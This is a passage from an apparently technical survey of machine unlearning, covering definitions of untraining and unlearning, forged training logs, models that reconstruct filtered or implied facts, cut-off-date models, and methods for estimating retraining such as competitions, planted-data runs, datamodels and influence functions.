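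Differential privacy has a similar limit. If a developer trains a model under a guarantee of ε per record, the model already counts as untrained on any single record. For k records, the standard guarantee weakens to kε. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee for ten records is 5, and an observer guessing whether the model was trained on them could be right more than 99% of the time. Unlearning a concept from such a model would still require a large change, because the guarantee doesn't stop the model from learning what many records have in common.

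The distinction between untraining and unlearning affects which tests are appropriate. A *membership inference* test, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, suits untraining. It cannot show that unlearning has succeeded, because a model may pass it for all ten pages and still know the year from other pages. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted data in which untraining methods failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data.

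The authors call their definition of unlearning a sketch, and its weak point is F*. A developer may be unable to find every example of a concept, and the examples in F don't determine which concept is meant. Ten pages about the WHO's founding could represent the year it was founded, the organisation or the history of the United Nations. When developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from large language models, the texts in their forget sets may never have been in the training data. Some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so many different examples that no natural F* exists. The authors exclude those abilities from the definition.

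The anniversary page raises the same problem. If F* contains only the pages that state the founding year, a model can unlearn the year and still work it out. Adding every page that implies the year brings the definition much closer to zero information, but the developer must then decide which pages imply it.

Triantafillou and colleagues consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They answer that these terms may describe either a method's input or its result. Giving a method ten documents can remove nothing, the documents' own influence, or a whole concept. The second objection is that each paper could state its own problem clearly. They reply that shared definitions would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods.

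Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues seem unlikely to agree on terms soon, because the former would reserve "machine unlearning" for what the latter call untraining. They also disagree about what kind of problem removing dangerous knowledge is. Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a retraining problem with a larger forget set, whereas Yoon and colleagues treat it as a matter of policy, because someone must decide whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. But that decision would also determine what F* contains, so a definition based on F* depends on the same policy choice.

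Yoon and colleagues' stricter usage still affects much more than the deleted text. They imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later has to remove them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, and a retrained model would lack that improvement, then the unlearned model has to lose it too, rather than just refuse to repeat the solutions.

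They also answer two doubts about the standard. The first is that a retrained model may make up answers because it lacks the evidence in the forget set. They accept this, since the standard covers only the removal of certain data's influence, not accuracy. The second is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models. They reply that a standard can be meaningful even if it is hard to check, and that researchers who cannot retrain should name the substitute they used, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set.

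### What the weights can prove

Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's weights cannot prove that a company retrained it without a user's data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder may have an identical spare from another friend to hand over, and can leave the castle as it is.

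A developer can do something similar with training data. At each step, the training program usually averages the adjustments that a batch of examples calls for. To hide an example, the developer looks for a batch without it that gives nearly the same average. Large batches make this easier, because their averages cluster around the mean for the whole dataset. If σ² is the variance of the adjustment for a single example, the probability that the average of b examples strays from the mean by t or more is at most

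σ² / (b t²).

With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, that is one in ten for batches of 1,000 and one in a hundred for batches of 10,000.

Even a complete training log may not prove that a model was trained without a particular example. Such a log lists the weights after each step and the batch that produced them, so that an inspector can repeat the steps. Thudi and colleagues took a small network that reads handwritten digits and searched for batches without a chosen image that could replace the batches containing it. With batches of 1,000, the recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged and submit a log in which the image never appears. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a company can support a claim of unlearning only by letting outsiders check which algorithm it ran.

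This is a strong objection to any definition based on whether training on R could have produced a particular set of weights. It is a weaker objection to definitions that compare distributions, because a network that training on R might occasionally produce need not be a typical result. Thudi and colleagues respond that a developer could make the distributions match too, by choosing substitute batches with the right frequencies. But a program that picks its batches that way is no longer the original training algorithm A. The distributional definition therefore still holds, although an inspector with only one set of weights cannot check whether the developer met it.

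Later work suggests that forged logs may be detectable. Repeating an honest training step on different hardware also gives slightly different weights, because of rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that existing forgeries leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who knows the normal size of the rounding errors could reject such forgeries. In theory, infinitely many batches can produce exactly the same step, but most would contain impossible data, such as pixels outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

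Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for linear regression and one-layer neural networks, the region of examples that could stand in for a deleted one shrinks at least in proportion to the error the inspector tolerates. At strict tolerances, an example drawn at random from ordinary data will almost never fall in that region. A forger would need highly unusual examples, and statistical tests on the submitted batches could detect them.

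These replies help only an inspector who has the log, because more than one training history could have produced the same final weights. This matters less to someone who wants to know what the model can do, since forging a log doesn't change the network. If the model could state the WHO's founding year before the forgery, it still can, and anyone can check by asking it. The limit matters more to a person who wants to know whether a company used their records, because they can't find out by questioning the model in this way.

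## What a model still knows when the data are left out

A model retrained from scratch without the forget set has never trained on that text, but it may still be able to reproduce it or work out what it said. The page about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary was an invented example, but researchers have found real ones.

### Completing text that a filter removed

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each time it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did so about 77,000 times and the largest about 176,000 times. They then deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training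 data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the rest.

The retrained models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, and this share varied little with model size. Luck can't explain this, because even a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would get all 25 right only about 7% of the time.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of every one. Many websites build their pages from a template. One genealogy site uses the same wording for its questions about the origins and coats of arms of the Irish McSweeney family and the English Ragsdale family. If a developer deletes both passages, a model can still learn the template from pages about other surnames and take the name from the prompt.

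An exact filter misses near-copies because a single different token breaks the match. Liu and colleagues therefore tried stricter filters, which delete a passage if it shares any run of n consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. At n = 5, the retrained model completed about 1% of the sequences, but the filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 1.6% at n = 10 and 0.05% for the exact filter. Unrelated documents often share short runs such as "at the end of the", so a filter this strict also deletes a lot of unrelated text.

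Most of what the models could still complete after the strictest filter was guessable, typically predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could complete a larger share of the remaining sequences. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model recreating a passage without a near-copy or a recognisable pattern to work from.

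In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-filter experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an openly published model with 1.5 billion weights. They chose 1,000 sequences that the original model could complete, replaced every training passage that contained one, and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4% of the sequences according to the main text, though an appendix gives only "above 60%". This share was higher than in the first experiment, possibly because many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions.

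Both experiments probably overstate the effect of the deletion. The researchers selected sequences that one model could complete, and another model trained on the same data would probably fail to complete some of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk also tracked the original OLMo model, which had trained on all the data. The share of sequences it completed was highest at the point in training used to select them, so some of the later failures had nothing to do with deletion.

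However, word-for-word completion is a demanding test of knowledge. A model that can't recite a deleted page about the WHO may still be able to state every fact on it. The 1% figure therefore describes how much of the wording survived a strict filter, and the share of the content could be much larger.

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, trying to teach models a text without showing it intact. They took passages of about 1,000 characters, too recent to be in the models' training data, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version they replaced about half of the tokens in every copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete the original passage exactly. The damage was in different places in each copy, so the copies together contained the whole text. A filter that examines one document at a time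 could let every copy through.

### Piecing together scattered evidence

A model can also learn a fact that no document states even in part. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city giving its approximate distance or direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known one, and several of the circles for City 50337 cross near Paris.

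When Treutlein and colleagues asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved would have been right 20% of the time. The prompt contained no distances, and the models answered without written reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food people commonly eat in the hidden city, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

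Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether a model without the fine-tuning could work out the city from up to 200 training examples in its prompt. It essentially failed when, again, it had to answer without written reasoning. This is only an indirect test of whether the fine-tuned models had merely stored the distances and worked out the city when asked, but the researchers conclude that those models probably inferred the cities during training.

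This case is awkward for the narrow reading of the zero-information definition. That reading changes only the sentences that state a fact, and no sentence states that City 50337 is Paris. The model therefore counts as ignorant of the city, even though it can often name it. On the wide reading, all the distances change with the city, so the weights hold information about it.

Each document may contribute very little evidence. In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the results of single coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, each toss provides on average only 0.037 bits of evidence that the bias is 80% rather than 70%. They calculated that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Yet the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to each bias identified the right coin in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all 8 runs with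 GPT-4. No single toss would give grounds for removal by a filter for dangerous documents.

The ability was unreliable. Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down a simple rule, such as "add 14", but struggled with more complicated ones. When the training data had no label for the thing a model had to infer, results were better than chance but poor. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they gave to both, so this conclusion may not hold for later models. Real training data could make the task harder, because the relevant evidence would be mixed with much irrelevant text, or easier, because the evidence would be more varied.

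*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is about a related kind of inference, in which a model uses facts from its earlier training to explain examples it encounters later. It also discusses evidence that models learn more from a source that agrees with their other training data than from one that contradicts it. This is a problem for Roger's idea of hiding a true statement among planted false ones, because a model may learn to believe the true one if it fits the rest of the corpus better.

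### Facts that follow from other facts

Some facts follow from just two or three others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictional woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model unlearns this but retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone can extract those two and deduce the third.

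They define *deep unlearning* to rule this out. Let B be the set of facts that a model knows, E the set that a developer erases, and Ω(B∖E) everything that follows from the remaining facts by a fixed list of rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(B∖E).

To remove the fact about Camila's child, the developer must erase that fact and at least one of the two facts that imply it, so there are two smallest sets of facts to erase. In a larger family, the smallest set can contain more than ten facts.

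To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules such as the one about husbands and fathers. They taught these facts to four language models, then used four unlearning methods to erase 55 relationships, one at a time. They measured *recall*, the share of a smallest set that a method erased (using whichever smallest set gave the highest share), and *accuracy*, the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. In the best result with a recall of at least 0.8, the model lost 23% of the other facts when a single relationship was removed.

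Even that target was lenient, because someone can still deduce the fact when recall is 0.8. A smallest set contains nothing unnecessary, so the fact still follows from what is left unless a method erases the whole of at least one such set.

The rule about Camila is also less certain than it looks, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, allow for such uncertain inferences. In one of their examples, a model no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the fact that it has a crater at its summit. They collect the related facts that an unlearned model still affirms, and a judge, either a person or a strong language model, scores how well these support the erased fact. They count unlearning as successful if the score stays below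 a chosen limit. By this standard, they found that ordinary tests overestimate how much models have forgotten. But the result depends on the judge, since a better-informed one may see connections that another misses.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to break the chains of inference in two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They chose 100 relationships between Harry Potter characters and looked for chains of other facts that imply each one. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley must be siblings if both are children of Arthur and Molly. A chain scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest link.

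The table gives the results for Gemma with gradient ascent, which fine-tunes a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The "cheapest cut" is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that, when erased, breaks every known chain. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

| Facts to erase | Average chain score | Answers on nearby facts that stayed the same | Score on a reasoning test |
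|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| The 100 relationships | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| The relationships and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| The relationships and the cheapest cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

The perfect score in the third row is worthless because the model no longer works. The smallest cut does much less damage but leaves many chains usable. Qwen gave better results. Its average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 when the developer had 50 relationships to erase, but fell to 0.73 for 200.

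A developer can cut only the chains they know about. Wang and colleagues found 2,618 valid chains by questioning Qwen and examining its internal activity, and 3,197 by searching a map of relationships compiled from the books. They also measured confidence with multiple-choice questions, so the facts in a broken chain may be suppressed rather than removed from the model. Filtering the training data avoids this second problem, but the developer still has to decide which supporting facts to leave out.

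### Models that stop at a date

A cut-off date avoids this decision. If a developer trains only on text written before 1914, no document should state or imply who won the First World War, unless an earlier author could have foreseen it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, describes several other such model families. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so that economists can test its forecasts without the risk that its training data included the outcomes. Ranke-4B has versions with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

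Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how surprising it found short descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes.

TypewriterLM and other historical models showed higher surprisal for events after their cut-offs than for earlier ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, surprisal varied comparatively little across the centuries.

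*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues tested it on events from *The New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature. The Decoder reported that the model's surprise rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

These measurements show only roughly how guessable later events were from earlier text. A model trained on pre-1930 text may assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch because of the vocabulary as much as the event. The tests also don't have the model predict what will happen next. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports some predictions by Talkie, including a second world war in 1936 and the everyday use of "flying machines" for transport. These few entertaining examples can't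 establish how often Talkie would be right.

A discovery may be easier to predict than an event when much of the knowledge behind it already exists. Nothing written in 1911 settled who would win the American election of 1936, but physicists already had much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity by 1915. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover the theory independently. Nobody has yet shown that one can. In early tests, Talkie wrote one-line computer programs, although modern programming languages did not exist in 1930. Its developers said that this ability still had "a long way to go".

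Other parts of science may imply dangerous technical knowledge, which makes it more like general relativity than like an election result. If a historical model rediscovered general relativity, that would therefore be strong evidence that leaving out the data isn't enough. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence that leaving out the data is enough, because the historical models don't reason well. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with far fewer weights than either, scored 77%.

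Filtering by date is not perfect either. Scans of old books contain library stamps and catalogue entries from later years, and one model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Luo, Shinnick and colleagues report that Talkie can correctly name the American president in 1936, which they attribute to later text leaking into the training data. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so one correct answer could be a good guess. Later knowledge can also leak in when developers use examples written by a modern model to teach a historical one to answer questions. To prevent this, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues allowed only training answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common function words.

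### Filtering out a skill

A developer may want a model to lack a whole skill, not just a fact. Suppose the developer removes all the cyberattack material it can find from the training data. The resulting model scores 80% on a hacking test, while a model trained on all the data scores 90%.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but the model could still do most of the test. This may be because hacking draws on general programming skill. A model that understands a piece of software well may find the flaw in it without having read about similar attacks.

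A simpler explanation, which the scores alone cannot rule out, is that the filter missed much of the relevant material. The scores also don't measure precisely how much the removed data contributed. To measure that, the developer would have to compare models that differ only in those data, and train several of each kind to separate the effect from chance. A score of 90% is also close to the maximum, so a harder test might reveal a larger loss. A hacking test measures whether a model can carry out a task, but it can't show whether the model lacks a particular fact, which is what developers want to know when they filter out, say, instructions for biological weapons, as the developers of the Deep Ignorance models tried to do.

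### Why absent data and absent knowledge come apart

A retrained model can hold no more information about a fact than the retain set does. How much the retain set holds depends on the filter and on how often the corpus repeats or implies the fact. Suppose 1,000 pages state the WHO's founding year and a filter catches 99% of them. Ten pages remain, and any one of them reveals the year. Near-copies and supporting facts also reveal it, but are harder to find.

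The model may learn much less than its training data contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk added paraphrases of four invented texts to OLMo's training data and adjusted their number during training until the model had learned some of the content. This took about 6.5 million tokens per text, and the final model still answered only 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. They aimed for a preset level of knowledge rather than the smallest sufficient amount of text, but the result suggests that a model of this size might learn nothing from ten pages that a filter missed. An imperfect filter can therefore work well for a rare, isolated fact.

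Filtering the training data offers less protection for a fact that follows from common knowledge, and that protection may shrink as models improve. When Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same distances and asked them to predict new ones, GPT-4 was off by about 180 kilometres on average and GPT-3.5 by about 280. A developer who trains a more capable model on the same filtered corpus therefore can't assume that the model will lack the same knowledge.

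## Estimating the counterfactual by comparing trained models

The retraining standard and the zero-information definition both concern the whole range of networks that training might have produced, so checking them means training repeatedly. Take the earlier example with a memorization score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If a researcher trains n networks with the example and n without it, the standard error of the estimated score is

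√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n] = √(0.33 / n).

With 100 networks of each kind, this is about 0.06. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 3,300 of each for just one forget set.

Developers usually train a large language model once. Researchers who want to test the definitions therefore work with small networks, plant many separate facts in one large training run, or try to predict what retraining would have done.

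### Thousands of small networks

The organisers of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, trained a classifier to estimate people's age group from photographs of their faces. The 1,121 teams had to make it forget some of those people, who accounted for about 2% of the training data, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

To judge the entries, the organisers estimated the ε of (ε,δ)-unlearning. As *Are we making progress in unlearning?* explains, comparing the weights directly was impractical, so they compared a single number, the network's confidence in the right age group for a forgotten photograph. They collected this number from N unlearned and N retrained networks, then looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best told the two groups apart. Let FPR be the share of unlearned networks that this rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the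 share of retrained networks that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate for that photograph is

ε̂ = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

If δ = 0 and both error rates are 20%, ε̂ is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A photograph's score halved with each additional 0.5 of ε̂, and the organisers averaged the scores over the forget set. They then lowered an entry's score if its networks were less accurate than retrained ones on other photographs.

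A low ε̂ is weaker than a guarantee. Someone who inspected the weights, or used a cleverer rule, might still separate the two groups.

The most rigorous version of this evaluation repeats the comparison 20 times, with 1,024 new networks of each kind each time. The table shows how many networks the organisers would have to train from scratch for this design and for three that need less compute.

| Design | Networks trained on all the data | Networks trained without the forget set |
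|---|---|---|
| New networks for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Random draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same networks for every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original network, unlearned 1,024 times per repetition | 1 | 1,024 |

During the competition, the organisers had the resources to run only the last design, with 512 retrained networks and no repetitions. They later found that the other three ranked the leading methods in much the same order. The one that needed the least compute gave too low a score to a method that adds no random noise of its own, perhaps because networks all derived from one original are too alike to cover the range of retrained networks.

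Several entries beat the published methods. The entry with the best score for forgetting alone pruned 99% of the network's weights, and it also lost the most marks for accuracy. The organisers also checked a measure that was common in earlier research and needs much less computation, the difference between the unlearned and retrained networks' average accuracy on the forget set. Methods with similar results on this measure often had very different scores based on ε̂. Retrained networks labelled 85.6% of the photographs in the forget set correctly, and an unlearned network can match that average while mislabelling different photographs.

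These results may not apply to other networks. The organisers used one network design and one training procedure, and when they applied the methods to a second dataset with little retuning, only some of the top entries kept their lead. They acknowledge that if evaluating an unlearning method takes more resources than retraining, there is no point in using the method. Evaluating a method once and then reusing it would solve this, but only if its performance on one forget set predicts its performance on the next.

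### Images outside the forget set

The competition's ε̂ covers only the forgotten photographs. *Attribute-to-Delete* proposes a measure that also works on retained and new images. For each image, it takes the margin by which a classifier favours the right label, and calculates the KL divergence between the margins of 100 retrained networks and those of 100 unlearned ones. An older test checks only whether an unlearned classifier treats forgotten images like images it never trained on. A classifier that answers at random passes that test but fails the new one, because retrained networks do not answer at random. Several earlier unlearning methods often did worse on the new measure than leaving the network unchanged.

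An unlearned network and a retrained one can agree on a forgotten image but disagree on a nearly identical one. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice. In some cases, both networks gave the same answer for the original image, but only the unlearned network still recognised the altered one. Hsu and colleagues call this *residual knowledge* and found it in more than 7% of the forgotten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

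This is consistent with Golatkar and colleagues' lemma that a guarantee about the weights covers every readout. A network's answer to an altered image is a readout, so if the unlearned and retrained weights had exactly the same distribution, the answers would too. The finding is a problem for approximate methods and for tests that use only the original images.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement is inevitable under approximate unlearning, but the theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the two networks already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. For images with many pixels, the probability that they disagree on a given image or a slightly altered version of it is then at least about

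2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)).

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is 5%, and at δ = 0 it is zero. Hsu and colleagues add that exact unlearning would remove all disagreement. That is true of the distributions, but two individual networks retrained with different seeds can still disagree about an altered image. The natural baseline for residual knowledge is how often two such networks disagree.

Fine-tuning the network to stop recognising the altered images reduces residual knowledge. A developer could easily take this fine-tuning too far, because retrained networks recognise many images they never trained on. Finding residual knowledge requires at least one retrained network for comparison. All the experiments used image classifiers.

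### Many experiments in one run

Instead of training many large language models, a researcher can train one and vary many texts at once. The researcher collects similar texts, randomly chooses which to include in the training data, trains the model, and compares how well it knows the included and excluded texts. The difference estimates the average effect of training on a text of that kind. It does not give the effect of any particular text or show how much the result would change with another random seed.

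*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of each model, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. The standard version used ordinary web text. The perturbed version used the same text with book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions inserted, and a random draw decided whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The project, which included some further models, took 200,000 hours of processor time, or about 130 days on its 64 processors.

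Some of the biographies come close to the experimenter's coin toss. Wei and colleagues invented the people and chose details such as their nationality at random, so nothing else in the training data depends on the answer. They chose names to suit the nationality, so a model can partly guess it from the name, but testing the model on biographies randomly left out of training shows how often it guesses correctly.

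Wei and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they asked the question. When they supplied the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus got the missing detail right almost every time after 16 repetitions, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. For the chat logs, the models did little better than chance when asked which of ten descriptions fitted a given username. When asked which of ten usernames fitted a given description, the same 8-billion-weight model reached 34% on chats that had appeared 64 times. Wei and colleagues therefore treat every such score as a lower bound on what a model has memorized.

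A text that appeared a given number of times left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized the text. Copies in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same number spread evenly through training. A document's presence in the training data is therefore poor evidence that the finished model knows its contents.

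The 8-billion-weight models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-weight models, so a larger model may memorize a text that a small model trained on the same data did not. A larger corpus raises the number of repetitions needed, so a threshold such as 16 repetitions is also hard to apply to a commercial model. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger *Hubble* corpus contains.

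Wei and colleagues also used the model pairs to test unlearning. They took texts that the largest perturbed model had been trained on 256 times, and used three unlearning methods to try to remove half of them. Ideally, the result would match the standard model on that half and the perturbed model on everything else. No method achieved this, and all three also degraded the model's performance on the half it was supposed to keep. This ideal combines two existing models as a substitute for a retrained model, which would have required another training run with only the texts to be kept.

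### When experiments interfere

Putting many experiments in one run works only if they leave each other alone. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. With ten experiments, there are 512 possible sets T for each one, far too many to check by training.

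Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments, including the repeat of the verbatim-completion study, into one training run, changing 1.8% of the data. To check whether the experiments affected each other's results, they took a partly trained model, briefly trained it further on data from one experiment at a time, and measured the results of all the others. This method can detect interference. For instance, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. They found no interference among their own experiments, although the method did not suit the verbatim-completion study. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them.

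Wei and colleagues checked for interference more directly by training three more models with 1 billion weights, each with only one category of insertions. These models matched the one that received all the categories together.

Both checks concern largely unrelated texts. If a researcher planted one page about the WHO's founding and another about its fiftieth anniversary, the model could work out one date from the other, so the two results would not be independent. Shared runs are therefore more useful for isolated facts, on which the competing definitions of ignorance mostly agree anyway, than for knowledge that follows from other knowledge.

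Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their run with models of four sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion weights. The planted data generally had more effect on larger models. Only models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve school mathematics problems of a type planted in the data, so testing only the smallest model would have missed this effect in the larger ones.

### A corpus made of nothing but planted facts

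Researchers can control all of the training data if they use artificial text instead of real text. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) generates a corpus in an artificial language whose sentences each state one fact, such as "subject 125, relationship 2, object 48". The basic version has 120,000 subjects with six relationships each, and each object is drawn at random from 400 candidates. Every fact therefore carries log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, and knowing the other facts doesn't help anyone guess it. A model with 31 million weights learns 95% of the facts in about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

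When models are this quick to train, the zero-information definition is almost testable as it stands. Someone could train 100 models with one value for a fact and 100 with another, apply the same eraser to all of them, and see whether any inspector can tell the two groups apart. That would take about 200 days on one processor, or a few days on a large cluster.

Iofinova and Alistarh instead used the corpus to study editing. They tried to make a model forget a whole relationship by fine-tuning it to give the same object for every subject. Like writing "1948" into every model, this could leave zero bits if the fine-tuning also destroyed the original trace. They found it hard to do this without badly damaging the rest of the model.

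They also built versions of the corpus in which one relationship determines another, or in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. These could be used to test whether an eraser also affects the facts that imply the one it removes. Iofinova and Alistarh say the approach trades realism for precision. The models are tiny, and each ordinary fact has only one wording, whereas web pages state the WHO's founding year in thousands of different ways.

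### Predicting the result of retraining

*Data attribution* aims to predict how a network would have behaved with different training data. One form of it, the *datamodel*, gives every training example i a coefficient βᵢ for a particular input. The predicted output of a network trained on a subset of the data is a constant plus the coefficients of the examples in that subset. Researchers find the coefficients by training networks on many random subsets and fitting a regression. To predict what retraining without the forget set F would do, they calculate

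current output − Σ βᵢ, summed over the examples in F.

This formula can give the wrong accuracy for the identical pages, whose text a network predicts with an accuracy of 0.9 after training on at least one copy and 0.1 otherwise. If there are two copies and each has an even chance of being in a random subset, adding one raises accuracy by 0.8 only when the other is missing. That happens half the time, so each coefficient is 0.4. If both copies are deleted, the formula correctly gives 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. If only one is deleted, it gives 0.5, although the true accuracy is still 0.9.

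If there are eleven copies, each one matters only when the other ten are all missing, which happens in about one in a thousand subsets. The eleven coefficients therefore add up to less than 0.01. Deleting all eleven copies would lower accuracy to 0.1, but the formula predicts almost no change. A linear datamodel built this way would fail badly for a fact like the WHO's founding year, which thousands of pages state.

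In *Attribute-to-Delete*, datamodels predicted outputs for image classifiers that closely matched those of retrained networks. When the forget set was chosen at random, the predictions could be made using only each image's effect on the network's output for that same image, but sets of related images also required the images' effects on each other's outputs.

The same work uses these predictions in an unlearning method called *datamodel matching*. Many older methods fine-tune a network to do worse on the forgotten examples without an estimate of how much worse a retrained network would do, so they stop too early for some examples and too late for others. Datamodel matching first predicts the retrained network's output for each forgotten image and for a sample of retained ones, then fine-tunes the existing network to give those outputs. In a trial that used outputs from real retrained networks,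 the fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. The predicted outputs worked nearly as well.

The 5% excludes the computation needed to build the datamodels, which took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs. A developer with many deletion requests can use the same datamodels for all of them. TRAK, a faster attribution method, needed about a thousandth of the computation. It predicted less accurately, but unlearning based on it still worked better than the earlier methods. *Attribute-to-Delete* covers only classifiers with few classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and predicting a separate output for each would take a great deal of computation.

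### Influence functions answer another question

*Influence functions* avoid retraining altogether. They start from the finished weights θ* and estimate how the weights would move if one training example z counted for slightly less:

θ₋z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where N is the number of examples, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the error on z (the direction in which that error rises fastest), and H describes how sharply the average error curves around θ*. Suppose a "network" has a single weight, which it sets to the mean of the numbers 4, 5 and 9 by minimising half the squared error. Here θ* = 6, H = 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 6 − 9 = −3, so the formula predicts that deleting the 9 moves the weight to 5. The true answer is 4.5. With thousands of numbers instead of three, the error would be negligible.

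That example has only one best weight, whereas a neural network has many sets of weights that fit its data about equally well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining and found that they often disagreed for neural networks. They traced the gap to five sources, of which three mattered most:

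- The estimate starts from the finished network, while retraining starts from random weights.
- Influence functions for neural networks include a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
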